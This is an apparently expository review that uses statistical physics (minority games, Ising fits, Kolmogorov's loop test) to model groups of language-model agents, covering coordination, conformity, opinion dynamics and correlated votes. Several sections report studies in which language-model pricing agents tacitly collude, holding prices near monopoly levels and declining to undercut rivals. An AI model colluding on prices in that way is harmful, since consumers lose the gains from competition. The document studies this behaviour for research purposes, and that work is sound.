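Goals also matter for judging an outcome. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to reach it together, are in conflict when their goals differ and they fail to cooperate, and collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense. An order parameter cannot separate these failures from success. For example, m = 1 both when 200 agents choose the same meeting time and when 200 sellers choose the high price.

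### El Farol and the minority game

Physicists have a good case that they can model agents with goals. It builds on a problem that the economist Brian Arthur described in 1994. People enjoy El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, only when it is no more than about 60 per cent full. Everyone decides independently whether to go, knowing only the past attendance. A forecast that everyone shares cannot be right, because if everyone expects an empty bar, they all go and fill it. Arthur gave simulated customers simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and each customer used whichever of its rules had worked best. Attendance fluctuated around 60 per cent.

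In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced this to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of agents, N, choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. The agents know only which side won in each of the last M rounds, so there are 2^M possible records. A strategy assigns a side to each record. With M = 2 there are four records and 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Each agent receives a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After every round it updates a score of how well each strategy would have done, then plays the highest-scoring one in the next round.

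Let a = +1 or −1 stand for an agent's side and A for the sum over all agents. If A = 5, five more agents chose +1 than −1. σ², the average of A² over many rounds, measures how badly the group coordinates, since a small σ² means nearly half of the agents win each time. If N agents choose by tossing coins, σ² = N, so with 101 agents the typical imbalance is about 10.

In large groups, σ²/N depends on only one ratio, which physicists call the control parameter:

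α = 2^M / N

For 101 agents with two strategies each, it works as follows.

| Rounds remembered (M) | α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | worse than tossing coins |
| 5 | 0.32 | close to the best coordination |
| 10 | 10 | only slightly better than tossing coins |

When α is small, there are few distinct strategies relative to the number of agents, so large crowds adopt whichever strategy has recently scored well, choose the same side and lose together. When α is large, the agents' strategies are almost unrelated, and their choices look random. At intermediate values, the choices of agents with opposite strategies partly cancel out.

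The transition is at α ≈ 0.34, in the limit of infinitely many agents. The record of past winners contains some information about which side will win next only above this value. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* (1999) calls the region below it the "maladaptive phase", because the agents' strategies cannot help them predict the next minority there. With a memory of ten rounds, this phase begins at about 3,000 agents.

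In 2000 Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, derived the long-run behaviour exactly for infinitely many agents. To do so, they replaced the record of past winners with a random signal that all agents respond to. They showed that one function of the agents' strategy choices always decreases as the agents learn, and found its minimum with methods developed for magnets with random couplings. The strategies that agents happen to receive play the part of the random couplings. The decreasing function, H, measures how predictable the winning side is:

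H = average over all signals of (average A after that signal)²

Each agent tries only to win, but together they remove the patterns that would let any of them win. The agents in this game have goals, keep score and change strategy, yet physicists can still calculate the group's behaviour from one ratio. That behaviour is qualitatively the same whether winners receive a fixed prize or one proportional to the imbalance.

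### Agents that allow for their own effect

It does matter that agents ignore the effect of their own choice when they score their strategies. Suppose 51 of the 101 agents choose +1 and 50 choose −1, so an agent on the +1 side loses. Its other strategy recommended −1, so the agent credits that strategy with a win. But if the agent had chosen −1, that side would have had 51 agents, and the agent would still have lost.

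Agents in the standard minority game always make this mistake, because they treat the total as if their own choice did not affect it. When the payoff is −aA, the unused strategy's score is too high by 2 whenever that strategy disagrees with the one in use. Two random strategies disagree half of the time, so the average error is 1. Marsili and colleagues let agents correct the error by adding a bonus η to the score of the strategy they are using. Agents ignore their own effect at η = 0 and fully account for it at η = 1.

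At η = 1, the function that decreases is σ² itself, so the agents reduce the imbalance and not just its predictability. An agent's gain from switching sides equals half of the resulting fall in A², which makes this a potential game. The group settles in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy, and the number of such equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the group. Adding agents always reduces the fluctuations, whereas at η = 0 it increases them once the group is in the maladaptive phase.

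Marsili and colleagues found that in the crowded phase of the minority game, fluctuations drop abruptly, by a finite amount, when agents give even an infinitesimal weight η to their own effect on the total, although that effect is only of relative order 1/N in a group of N agents. They conclude that the standard minority game differs from a Nash equilibrium because its agents ignore their own effect, not because they learn by trial and error instead of reasoning deductively.

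Both camps can cite this result as support. Physicists solved the game for both kinds of agent, but they had to know which kind was playing, and they couldn't determine that from N or M. A language model that knows the rules and the number of players could make the correction for some prompts but not others.

### Learning that never settles

In the minority game, learning leads to a steady state that physicists can describe. In many other games it may not. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013), in "Complex dynamics in learning complicated games", studied two players who each have many possible moves, with payoffs drawn at random and then held fixed. Both players learn by a rule that experimental economists use to describe people. If xⱼ is the probability of move j and uⱼ is the payoff it would earn on average against the opponent's current play, then

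new xⱼ ∝ xⱼ^(1−λ) exp(βuⱼ)

Here λ is the rate at which the player forgets earlier experience, and β measures how strongly it favours better moves. If λ = 1, the player remembers nothing and the formula becomes the logit rule, extended to many options.

Galla and Farmer found three regimes. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly settle on one stable pattern of play. Players with long memories and similar interests also settle, but on any of a huge number of patterns. Players with long memories and opposed interests often never settle, because each keeps adapting to the other. Their play can become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to very different moves later. Nobody can forecast individual moves far ahead in this regime, and an equilibrium is also a poor guide because the players do not stay near one.

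Galla and Farmer calculated where the single stable pattern breaks down, using the kind of methods that physicists apply to disordered magnets. James Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the calculation to more players in "The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players" and found that the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Physics can therefore predict when the agents' behaviour will be unpredictable, at least for random payoffs. Real games have more structure, which can make them easier or harder to learn.

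*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) cites a proof that fast learning without communication can make attendance at the bar chaotic. The equilibrium still correctly predicts average attendance, but customers are worse off because they need the bar to be bearable every week, not just on average.

### Language models at the bar

Takata and colleagues placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. The bar was comfortable when it held fewer than 12 agents, and those inside learned whether it was comfortable. The agents could move one square at a time and exchange messages with others nearby. In all ten runs, the number inside rose and then levelled off slightly above 12.

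That is close to what Arthur's simple rules produce. Agents inside the bar chose to stay put 76 per cent of the time when it was comfortable and 42 per cent when it was crowded. An exit rate that jumps at the crowding threshold is enough to hold attendance near it. Among agents outside, the share staying put rose from 39 to 81 per cent when the bar was crowded, which Takata and colleagues describe as waiting. But these agents were not told how crowded the bar was. The bar also filled up late in each run, so the agents still outside by then may have been those that had settled there. Agents also stayed longer in a crowded bar if they had already been there a long time, which a rule based only on current attendance would not reproduce.

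The experiment provides little evidence about strategy because the prompt gave the agents no task and no payoffs. Mori and Johnson (2026) supplied both in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a resource with a capacity of one or two. Requesting it won a point if the number of requests stayed within capacity, not requesting it won a point if the number exceeded capacity, and the wrong choice lost a point. The agents knew these rules, the number of players and the capacity.

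When four agents shared a resource with capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8 per cent. Agents that decided by coin toss would overload it in 31 per cent. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make collective failure more likely, though they warn that the runs also differed in personality prompts and in how the program added randomness.

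Coin-tossing is a good target for a safe system, but it is not what game theory predicts for players who want points. Suppose each of the four goes with probability p. An agent that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, and one that stays away wins if all three go. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. At this equilibrium the resource is overloaded in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to that figure, so their poor showing against coin-tossing may owe more to the payoffs than to bad reasoning. The larger models did worse than the equilibrium.

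Personality prompts had an even greater effect. For three agents and a capacity of one, the same calculation gives p = 0.5 and an overload rate of 50 per cent. When the prompt called all three agents cautious, the rate was 25 per cent. It was 70 per cent for contrarians, 81 per cent for agents that believed in trends and 89 per cent for optimists. Neither equilibrium theory nor feedback over the rounds explains this spread, but a very crude model of independent choices can. Three agents that each go 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, overload the resource in 90 per cent of rounds. Mori and Johnson attribute much of the overload to similar reasoning that leads agents to act in sync, but the optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated by their own measure, and those agents overloaded the resource mostly because each went too often.

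Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, built a version closer to physics, with seven agents that used small, old models of 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read the recent attendance figures and predicted the next one. Separate code, which was given the capacity C, turned the prediction into a probability of going. In the more elaborate versions, agents could learn to follow their model's prediction or do the opposite.

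When the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, coin-tossing at a rate of C/N caused the fewest overloads. Above that point, diverse agents that learned did better and rarely overloaded the resource. The crossover was also near one half in groups of 11 and 15 agents. Johnson attributes part of the pattern to the size of the blocs that move together, since each bloc adds the square of its size to the variance of attendance. Seven agents acting as one contribute 49, while two blocs of three and a single agent contribute 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Splitting a herd into smaller blocs therefore reduces overload when capacity is scarce.

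A coarse model with one ratio did well here, but the experiment was favourable to it because the agents could not reason about each other and Johnson's code sorted them into groups with similar dispositions. Because the code did the sorting, the results do not show that language models form such groups by themselves.

All of these groups are small. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the cost of running larger groups by having each model write a strategy in advance instead of choosing every move. This also makes the agents more like those in the minority game, which follow strategy tables fixed at the start.

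### Language models that set prices

Pricing is a better test of anticipation, because undercutting a rival pays today and may cost money later. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts earns 15 once, after which the rival drops its price for good and both earn 6. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The high price therefore survives if

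δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) ≈ 0.56

Patient sellers can thus keep prices high without any agreement, as long as each can see whether the other has undercut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a model of this kind to predict what versions of DeepSeek-R1 would do. They set an agent's patience by telling it the period over which to maximise profit. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but did not know the demand function.

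| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rival prices, one with less | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The first two rows are a small demonstration of the Lucas critique. The two pairs used the same model in the same market and differed only in their stated objective, yet a curve fitted to the patient pair's prices would have failed for the short-sighted pair. Game theory predicted the direction of this change, and also that unequal patience or unequal data would weaken collusion. It did not predict the size of the effects, and the rise in price from two sellers to three goes against the usual expectation that each new rival makes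 collusion harder. Part of that rise may come from measuring prices against the competitive price, which normally falls when a seller joins the market.

The theory also made no prediction about mixing models of different sizes. Keppo and colleagues found that the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put models from four providers into one market and found that diversity by itself does not reduce collusion. Something similar may already happen outside the laboratory. In a study that Keppo and colleagues cite, Assad and colleagues found higher margins only where all local competitors had adopted pricing software.

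### A simple rule that fits one kind of seller

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a coarse model on language-model sellers. In their main market, two sellers offer identical goods and all buyers go to the cheaper one, so the single-round equilibrium price is close to cost. Most standard learning algorithms reached that equilibrium, although some needed millions of periods. Excluding one algorithm that was an exception, 20 of 21 pairings reached it.

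The language models set different prices depending on how the researchers deployed them. In one arrangement, the model saw the full list of past prices, including its rival's, and set a price every period. When two such sellers competed, prices stayed high and consumers received 15 per cent of the gains from trade. In the other, the model saw a summary of its own results without the rival's prices. Every 25 periods it gave a probability for each price on a list, and a program drew prices using these probabilities. Two such sellers soon approached the competitive price, and consumers received 95 per cent of the gains.

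For the second kind of seller, Bichler and colleagues found a simple rule that predicts its behaviour. It gives each price k on the list a score:

Sₖ = vₖ − b × max(k − m, 0)

where vₖ is the recent profit at that price, m is the price the seller has lately used most, and b is a penalty for going higher. (A further penalty for failed prices turned out to be close to zero.) The seller moves some probability towards high-scoring prices and otherwise keeps its previous mix. The rule contains no beliefs about the rival.

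The researchers fitted one set of parameters to seven match-ups and tested it on runs left out of the fit. When the rule replaced the language model for a whole run, its final price differed from the model's by 0.020 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 0.36. The alternatives had errors of 0.033 to 0.074. A physicist would consider this a success because a few fitted numbers reproduced the language model's behaviour in a competitive game, including against opponents that kept adapting.

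The rule does not explain the sellers that saw their rival's prices. Their notes mentioned the rival's behaviour, such as avoiding a price war, in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for sellers that did not see those prices. They sometimes declined to undercut because they expected the rival to respond with lower prices. Such notes may not reflect what drives a model's choices, but the prices fit them. In one run, the opponent was a simple program that raised its price a step after each sale and lowered it a step after each period without one. From the third period the language model matched its price exactly. A tie splits the buyers, so the program kept selling and raising its price, and by period 21 both sellers had reached the ceiling. The model could have won all the buyers in any of those periods by undercutting.

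Further tests, in a market with differentiated goods, traced the contrast to the information the models received, not the form of their answers. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices, or summarising the history, roughly halved the excess over the competitive level. The same language model can therefore behave like a strategic agent or a particle-like one, which makes it hard to classify. A researcher who fitted the simple rule to sellers that couldn't see rival prices, then applied it to sellers that could, would predict competitive prices but find prices close to the monopoly level.

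Equilibrium theory is also of limited use for predicting prices in these markets. In a repeated game, sufficiently patient sellers can sustain almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels, so the theory doesn't predict which price they will reach. In single runs where sellers saw all prices, four sellers held the ceiling price from period 74 onwards, while three sellers kept undercutting each other and then raising prices again. Bichler and colleagues call these patterns "price regimes" rather than equilibria. To show that a pattern is an equilibrium, they would have to change one seller's policy, let its rivals respond, and show that the seller could not earn substantially more.

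## Does agreement come from influence or from shared bias?

Spins, stored tables and games all describe agents that respond to one another. But a hundred copies of one language model can agree without reading any messages, because they all have the same leaning. In the choice rule, the coupling J represents influence and the field h represents a leaning. Which of them produced the agreement cannot be inferred from the average opinion m.

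In a biased group on a square grid, J = 0 and h = 2.8, with β absorbed into both numbers, so each agent says yes 99.6 per cent of the time whatever its neighbours do. In a coupled group on the same grid, h = 0 and J = 0.71 per neighbour. Once both groups have settled on yes, m is about 0.99 in each. If a developer then resets every agent to no, the biased group returns to yes as soon as each agent has chosen again. The coupled group stays on no, because an agent with four neighbours on no picks yes only 0.3 per cent of the time.

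### A grid of agents with nothing to discuss

De Nobili tried to measure the two numbers separately. Each agent sits on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so it has four neighbours. A program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of its neighbours' states, each yes or no, and prompts it with "What state would you like to have?" The agents have no topic or personas. All agents on a grid run on the same small model: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) or Mistral 7B.

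De Nobili swaps the labels in half of the runs to expose a preference for one word. In these runs, the program exchanges "yes" and "no" in every prompt and records a reply of "yes" as −1. Unlike De Marzo and colleagues, De Nobili keeps one labelling for a whole run, so the preference stays visible. Runs can end on either side under either labelling if agents only follow their neighbours, but if agents prefer the word "yes", normal runs end near +1 and swapped runs near −1.

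The side did depend on the labelling. At the sampling temperature where the fluctuations peaked, Llama's runs centred on m = 0.8 with normal labels and −0.8 with swapped ones, with no overlap. Phi-4-mini's centred on 0.65 and −0.65. Someone who pooled the runs without noting the labels would see two opposite consensus states, as in a magnet below its critical temperature.

Mistral's runs centred on 1.0 and −0.5, which De Nobili attributes to the model's strong preference. But a preference for a word, however strong, should produce values of equal size and opposite sign, because the agents read and write the same words before and after the swap. The mismatch more likely comes from something the swap left unchanged, such as how the program handled unclear replies, or from runs that had not settled.

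### The ratio of field to coupling

De Nobili then fitted the agents' replies with

logit P = 2(h + Jk)

where P is the probability of yes, logit P is the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), and k is the sum of the four neighbours' states, from −4 to 4. At the lowest sampling temperature, Llama had J ≈ 0.35 and h ≈ 2.8. If all four neighbours say no, k = −4 and the log-odds are 2 × (2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still says yes 94 per cent of the time. With four neighbours on yes, it says yes 99.98 per cent of the time.

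Llama therefore does respond to its neighbours. Changing all four from yes to no multiplies the odds that an agent answers no by about 270, but those odds start so low that it still seldom does. The 94 per cent figure also depends on the fitted curve, because an agent on a grid that is nearly all yes rarely has four neighbours that answer no.

De Nobili proposes the ratio h/J, an agent's own leaning divided by the pull of one neighbour, as a measure of how far a consensus reflects bias. For Llama the ratio is 8, which De Nobili describes as bias dominating by nearly an order of magnitude. But each agent has four neighbours, and if their pulls simply add up, all four pull half as hard as the leaning when they agree. The ratio is then the number of unanimous neighbours needed to cancel the leaning, so its importance depends on how many neighbours an agent has.

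The other two models showed even less influence. Phi-4-mini's J was about zero at every temperature. Mistral's J was between 0.1 and 0.2 with large uncertainty, and its field stayed substantial at the highest temperatures.

### Three exponents and a coincidence

If these groups had an Ising transition, the peak susceptibility on an L-by-L grid would grow as L to the power 1.75. De Nobili found the following exponents.

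| Model | Exponent | Growth of the peak when L doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 2.0 times |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.75 ± 0.13 | 3.4 times |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 4.0 times |

Phi-4-mini's exponent matches the Ising value exactly, but De Nobili calls this a coincidence. The Ising exponent arises because influence passes from neighbour to neighbour until distant spins move together, which cannot happen when J is zero. Phi-4-mini's field falls from about 2.7 to almost zero as the sampling temperature rises to 0.3, so the group shifts quickly from nearly all answering yes to answering at random. This shift produces a sharp peak, which happened to grow with grid size at the Ising rate on grids of 10 to 24 agents a side.

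The explanation is incomplete, because a falling field does not make the peak grow with L. De Nobili calculates the susceptibility as

χ = (N/T)(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²)

where N = L² is the number of agents, T is the sampling temperature and the angle brackets are averages over time and over runs. For independent agents the variance of m falls as 1/N, which cancels the N in front, so the exponent should be 0. Phi-4-mini's peak must have grown for another reason, perhaps because runs settled at different levels.

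Differences between runs probably explain Mistral's exponent too. If half of the runs have |m| = 1.0 and half have 0.5, the variance of |m| is 0.0625 at any grid size, so χ grows in proportion to N and the exponent is 2. For the largest grid (1,225 agents), this gives a χ of about 64 at T = 1.2, which is most of the roughly 80 that De Nobili reports. The evidence against an Ising transition is still good, but it comes much more from the fitted J and h and the swapped labels than from the exponents.

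Raising the sampling temperature T could not have produced an Ising transition in these groups. If the model's scores for yes and no differ by A + Bk before division by T, then the field is h = A/(2T) and the coupling is J = B/(2T), so raising T shrinks both by the same factor. A tenfold increase in T would reduce Llama's h from 2.8 to 0.28, but it would also reduce J to 0.035, and the transition requires J ≈ 0.44 and no field. This calculation is approximate, but no model's field disappeared while its coupling stayed strong.

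### Why richer experiments find more influence

El and colleagues seem to contradict these results, since their forecasts fell to about chance for most models when they removed all interaction from the fitted rule. Model size cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. In the fit by El and colleagues, a friend's vote has a weight F of 1.94 on mathematics and 2.34 on politics. F corresponds to 2J, so if the published weights are per neighbour, J is about 1.0 on mathematics and 1.2 on politics, around three times De Nobili's value.

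Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because balanced accuracy gives no credit for predicting a leaning shared by the whole group. In plain accuracy, always guessing the more common answer scores 87 per cent for Llama's political groups. The full rule scores 90 per cent when predicting one step ahead and 81 per cent over several rounds, while the rule without interaction scores 49 per cent on the same votes. The rule without interaction predicts leanings badly on new questions, but the agents may still have had them.

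A fairer baseline than the interaction-free rule is to predict that each agent will repeat the vote it cast before any messages, because that vote shows the agent's own leaning. Over several rounds, the full rule beats this baseline by 4 to 13 points of balanced accuracy. Including influence therefore improves the forecast, but by much less than the comparison with the interaction-free rule suggests.

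The best evidence of influence in these groups is that agents respond differently to friends and opponents. The researchers assigned the ties at random, and an opponent's message differs from a friend's only in the heading above it. A shared bias would affect an agent the same way under either heading. But for Llama on politics, a friend's vote weighs about seven times as much as an opponent's, so the agents must be responding to who sent the message.

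The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining gap. El and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied, which excludes those with strong shared leanings. De Nobili's prompt gives agents two words to choose between and no basis for choosing except preference. Personas also spread out the agents' leanings, which weakens a common field without making the agents more open to influence.

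Reasoned messages may strengthen the coupling, but neither study varied them separately. Coupling does not require them, because De Marzo and colleagues found strong majority-following in larger models that saw only names and letters. De Nobili acknowledges that rewording the prompt can dramatically change the balance of J and h.

Newer models also respond to a majority if its answer is one they might have given. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill a gap in a sentence. They asked each question 100 times on its own and 100 times after listing the answers of invented participants, who all chose the less favoured of two words. With ten participants, that word's share rose by 49 percentage points if the model often chose it without seeing other answers.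 For words the model never chose on its own, the share rose by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and by 0 if it was distant.

Participants may have influenced the model even where the measured rise is 0. If they add 3 to the log-odds of a word that the model alone picks 30 per cent of the time, its share rises to 90 per cent. If the model alone picks the word once in 10,000 times, the same addition raises its share only to 0.2 per cent, which a hundred trials would probably miss. The average rise was almost the same with five participants as with ten, so their influence did not keep growing as their number increased.

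### Separating persuasion from a common destination

When two agents' opinions move closer together, the agents may be persuading each other, or each may be moving toward the same opinion on its own. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) separates these possibilities in conversations between pairs of agents. Each agent started with an opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) on one of twelve topics, such as climate change or whether pizza is better than sushi. The pair exchanged arguments for five rounds, and the researchers measured both opinions after each round.

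Leaving out the gradual weakening of each effect over the rounds, their model of one agent's change of opinion is

Δx = a(y − x) + t(b − x) + g(2 − x) + r(y₀ − x)

Here x is the agent's opinion and y is its partner's. The term with a is influence. The term with t is topic bias, a pull towards the opinion b that the model acquired in training. The term with g is agreement bias, a pull towards "strongly agree" regardless of the statement. The last term applies only to the agent that speaks second and is a pull towards the first speaker's initial opinion y₀.

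Suppose b = 0 and the agents start at 2 and −2. Influence with a = 0.25 moves the first agent by −1, and so does topic bias with t = 0.5, so we cannot tell from this conversation which one caused the change. If both agents start at 2, only topic bias moves them, each by −1. Brockers and colleagues therefore ran every combination of starting opinions. They also used negated statements, such as "Climate change is not an important issue to address", which reverse the sign of b but leave the pull towards agreement unchanged.

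On its own, topic bias explained more of the changes in opinion than any other effect in all six models, and influence came second in most. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, influence had an effect at least as large as topic bias, but these models changed their opinions least, and Grok's agents hardly moved closer together. The researchers note that influence looks large in these two models partly because their biases are small.

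Llama 3.1 8B had a strong agreement bias, comparable to its topic bias and to the influence between agents. This fits its preference for "yes" on De Nobili's grid. Okawa's model of debates includes a similar field.

To test whether the topic term reflects the model's own opinion, Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of the open model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The fitted b changed with the training, and only the version trained on strong disagreement had a negative b when it started from strong disagreement. The influence term also tended to be larger than in the original model, probably because agents with different built-in opinions no longer move toward the same opinion.

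### What agreement is worth as evidence

Developers often treat agreement among agents as a sign that the answer is right. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' being right, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the variance of the average of N votes does not shrink to zero as N grows unless ρ, the average correlation between the voters' errors, is zero. The N votes are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language-model judges, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

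De Nobili argues that agreement is real evidence only when h/J is about 1 or less, because it then reflects influence rather than shared bias. Shared bias does weaken the evidence, but so does influence, because it makes votes dependent. If 99 agents copy the first one, their unanimous answer provides no more evidence than the first agent's answer alone. Influence improves a group's answer when agents pass on information that others lacked, which may be how the mathematics groups studied by El and colleagues corrected wrong majorities. On De Nobili's grid, a neighbour's "yes" contains no such information, and neither answer is correct.

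### Riedl's test for coordination

Agents can also change their answers together because they receive the same signal at the same time. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies this with a game in which ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50 and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not communicate, and the program tells them only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all use the same strategy, their guesses rise and fall together and can reach only totals divisible by ten. To hit other targets, they have to adjust their guesses differently.

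Riedl looks for synergy, which is information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. For example, if the next move depends on whether exactly one of two agents guessed high, neither guess alone predicts it. Synergy can also appear by accident, so Riedl compares the real records with shuffled ones. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes stable roles. Another rearranges the timing, which disrupts how agents adjust to each other. Riedl also subtracts the behaviour of simulated agents that search for the number independently.

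Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, added personas, and personas with an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Groups in all three conditions showed synergy in the simpler tests. The strictest test sorted guesses into three levels and subtracted a baseline of independent searchers. In that test, only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy (p = 0.025, compared with 0.90 for personas alone and 0.999 for plain instructions).

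This result is fragile. When Riedl kept the three levels but subtracted a straight-line trend over time instead, the plain and persona groups passed and the third condition failed, which Riedl attributes to a lack of statistical power. The three conditions also solved the task about equally often. In separate runs, groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

The test helps determine whether agents complement one another, but it cannot show why they agree. Agents that always say yes score zero whether they persuaded each other or never interacted, because a constant answer contains no information about what comes next.

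### An experiment that would settle it

Observing a group without intervening is rarely enough to tell whether its members agree because of influence or shared bias. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that shared traits and influence can produce the same patterns in social networks, and that separating them requires strong assumptions. This problem also applies to copies of one model, which share almost all their traits. A partial remedy is to compare agreement in different places. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) does this with agents that write on shared pages. The rate at which two uses of a convention matched was 0.19 higher on the same page than on different pages. A bias common to all the agents would raise both rates, so it would not by itself explain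 the difference.

A developer who controls the system can do better by inventing the messages. Each agent keeps its real prompt and persona and answers the real question many times, but the developer fills its inbox at random. For an agent with four neighbours, the inbox should range from four messages for yes to four for no, with the labels swapped half of the time. The slope of the log-odds against k gives J, and the value at k = 0 gives h. Running a thousand queries for each of the five vote counts under both labellings takes 10,000 calls per type of agent, far fewer than De Nobili's billion. Running the test with bare votes and again with reasoned messages would show how much the reasons add. Including an empty inbox would show whether messages shift the agent's leaning regardless of which side they support.

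The measured h and J should predict how whole groups behave. To check this, the developer starts half of the groups with 90 per cent of agents on yes and half with 90 per cent on no, then runs each kind with and without messages. If all groups end on the same side with majorities of the same size, the agreement comes from shared bias. If groups with messages stay where they started, influence is strong enough to hold them there. If groups with messages all reach the same side but agree more closely than groups without, influence is amplifying a bias, as in the naming games of Flint and colleagues.

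The developer also needs questions with known answers to measure how much evidence the agreement provides. If unanimous groups are right no more often than a single agent that gives the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is correct, whatever caused it.

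## When do interacting agents have an energy function?

Measuring J and h for every agent is enough to simulate a group, but the group may still have no energy function. When detailed balance holds, the energy E fixes the ratio between the probability w of each move and that of its reversal:

w(a→b) / w(b→a) = exp(−β[E(b) − E(a)])

A move that lowers the energy is therefore more likely than the reverse move. The statement "the group lowers its energy" is literally true only if one function E satisfies this equation for every possible move.

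### Kolmogorov's loop test

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found a way to check for such a function without knowing what it is. Choose a closed loop of arrangements, such as a → b → c → a, and multiply the probabilities of the moves around it. Then do the same in the opposite direction. If the group can get from any arrangement to any other, an energy function exists exactly when the two products are equal for every loop:

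w(a→b) w(b→c) w(c→a) = w(a→c) w(c→b) w(b→a)

The energy changes around a loop add up to zero because the loop ends in the arrangement where it began. Conversely, if every loop passes the test, we can set the energy of one arrangement to zero and find the energy of any other by adding up the logarithms of the ratios along any path to it, since all paths then give the same answer. *Reversibility and Stochastic Networks* (Kelly, 1979) is the standard textbook on processes that pass the test.

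When agents update one at a time, it is enough to check loops of four moves, in which two agents switch and then switch back while the others stay put. Longer loops break up into loops of this kind.

### A pair that cycles for ever

In the earlier pair, agent A copies B while B does the opposite of A. Suppose each succeeds with probability 0.9 and a program repeatedly picks one at random to update. Going once round their cycle takes four successes, two by each agent, so the cycle has weight 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. In the opposite direction, all four moves are failures, so the weight is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. (The chance that the program picks the right agent is the same in both directions and cancels.) The two weights differ, so the pair has no energy function.

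The pair cycles forever, completing a loop about every ten updates on average. It spends a quarter of its time in each of the four arrangements, as two coin-tossing agents would, so the cycle shows only in the order of the moves. One could still define an energy from these shares of time, π, as −ln π, but it would be the same for every arrangement and would not explain why the pair moves mostly in one direction.

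Game theorists call this game matching pennies. A wins if the two choices match and B wins if they differ, so one of them always has a reason to switch. Kiraly, in a thesis on games and spin models, splits games into parts of four elementary types, one of which is cyclic dominance. A game has an energy function exactly when it has no cyclic part. Fruchart and Vitelli (2026), in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, describe a pair like A and B as having two energies, one for each side, that the pair cannot minimise at the same time. Their everyday example is a predator chasing fleeing prey.

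### Unequal influence

Opposed aims are not the only cause of failure. The table gives the two loop weights for four pairs, always starting from agreement.

| A copies B with probability | B copies A with probability | Loop weight, B switches first | Loop weight, A switches first | Time in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0049 | 0.0729 | 80% |
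| 0.9 | 0.5 (ignores A) | 0.2025 | 0.0025 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 (opposes A) | 0.6561 | 0.0001 | 50% |

Only the pair with equal influence has an energy function. When A copies B with probability 0.7 and B copies A with probability 0.9, they agree 80 per cent of the time, but A usually breaks the agreement and B follows. A group can therefore reach a stable majority without having an energy function.

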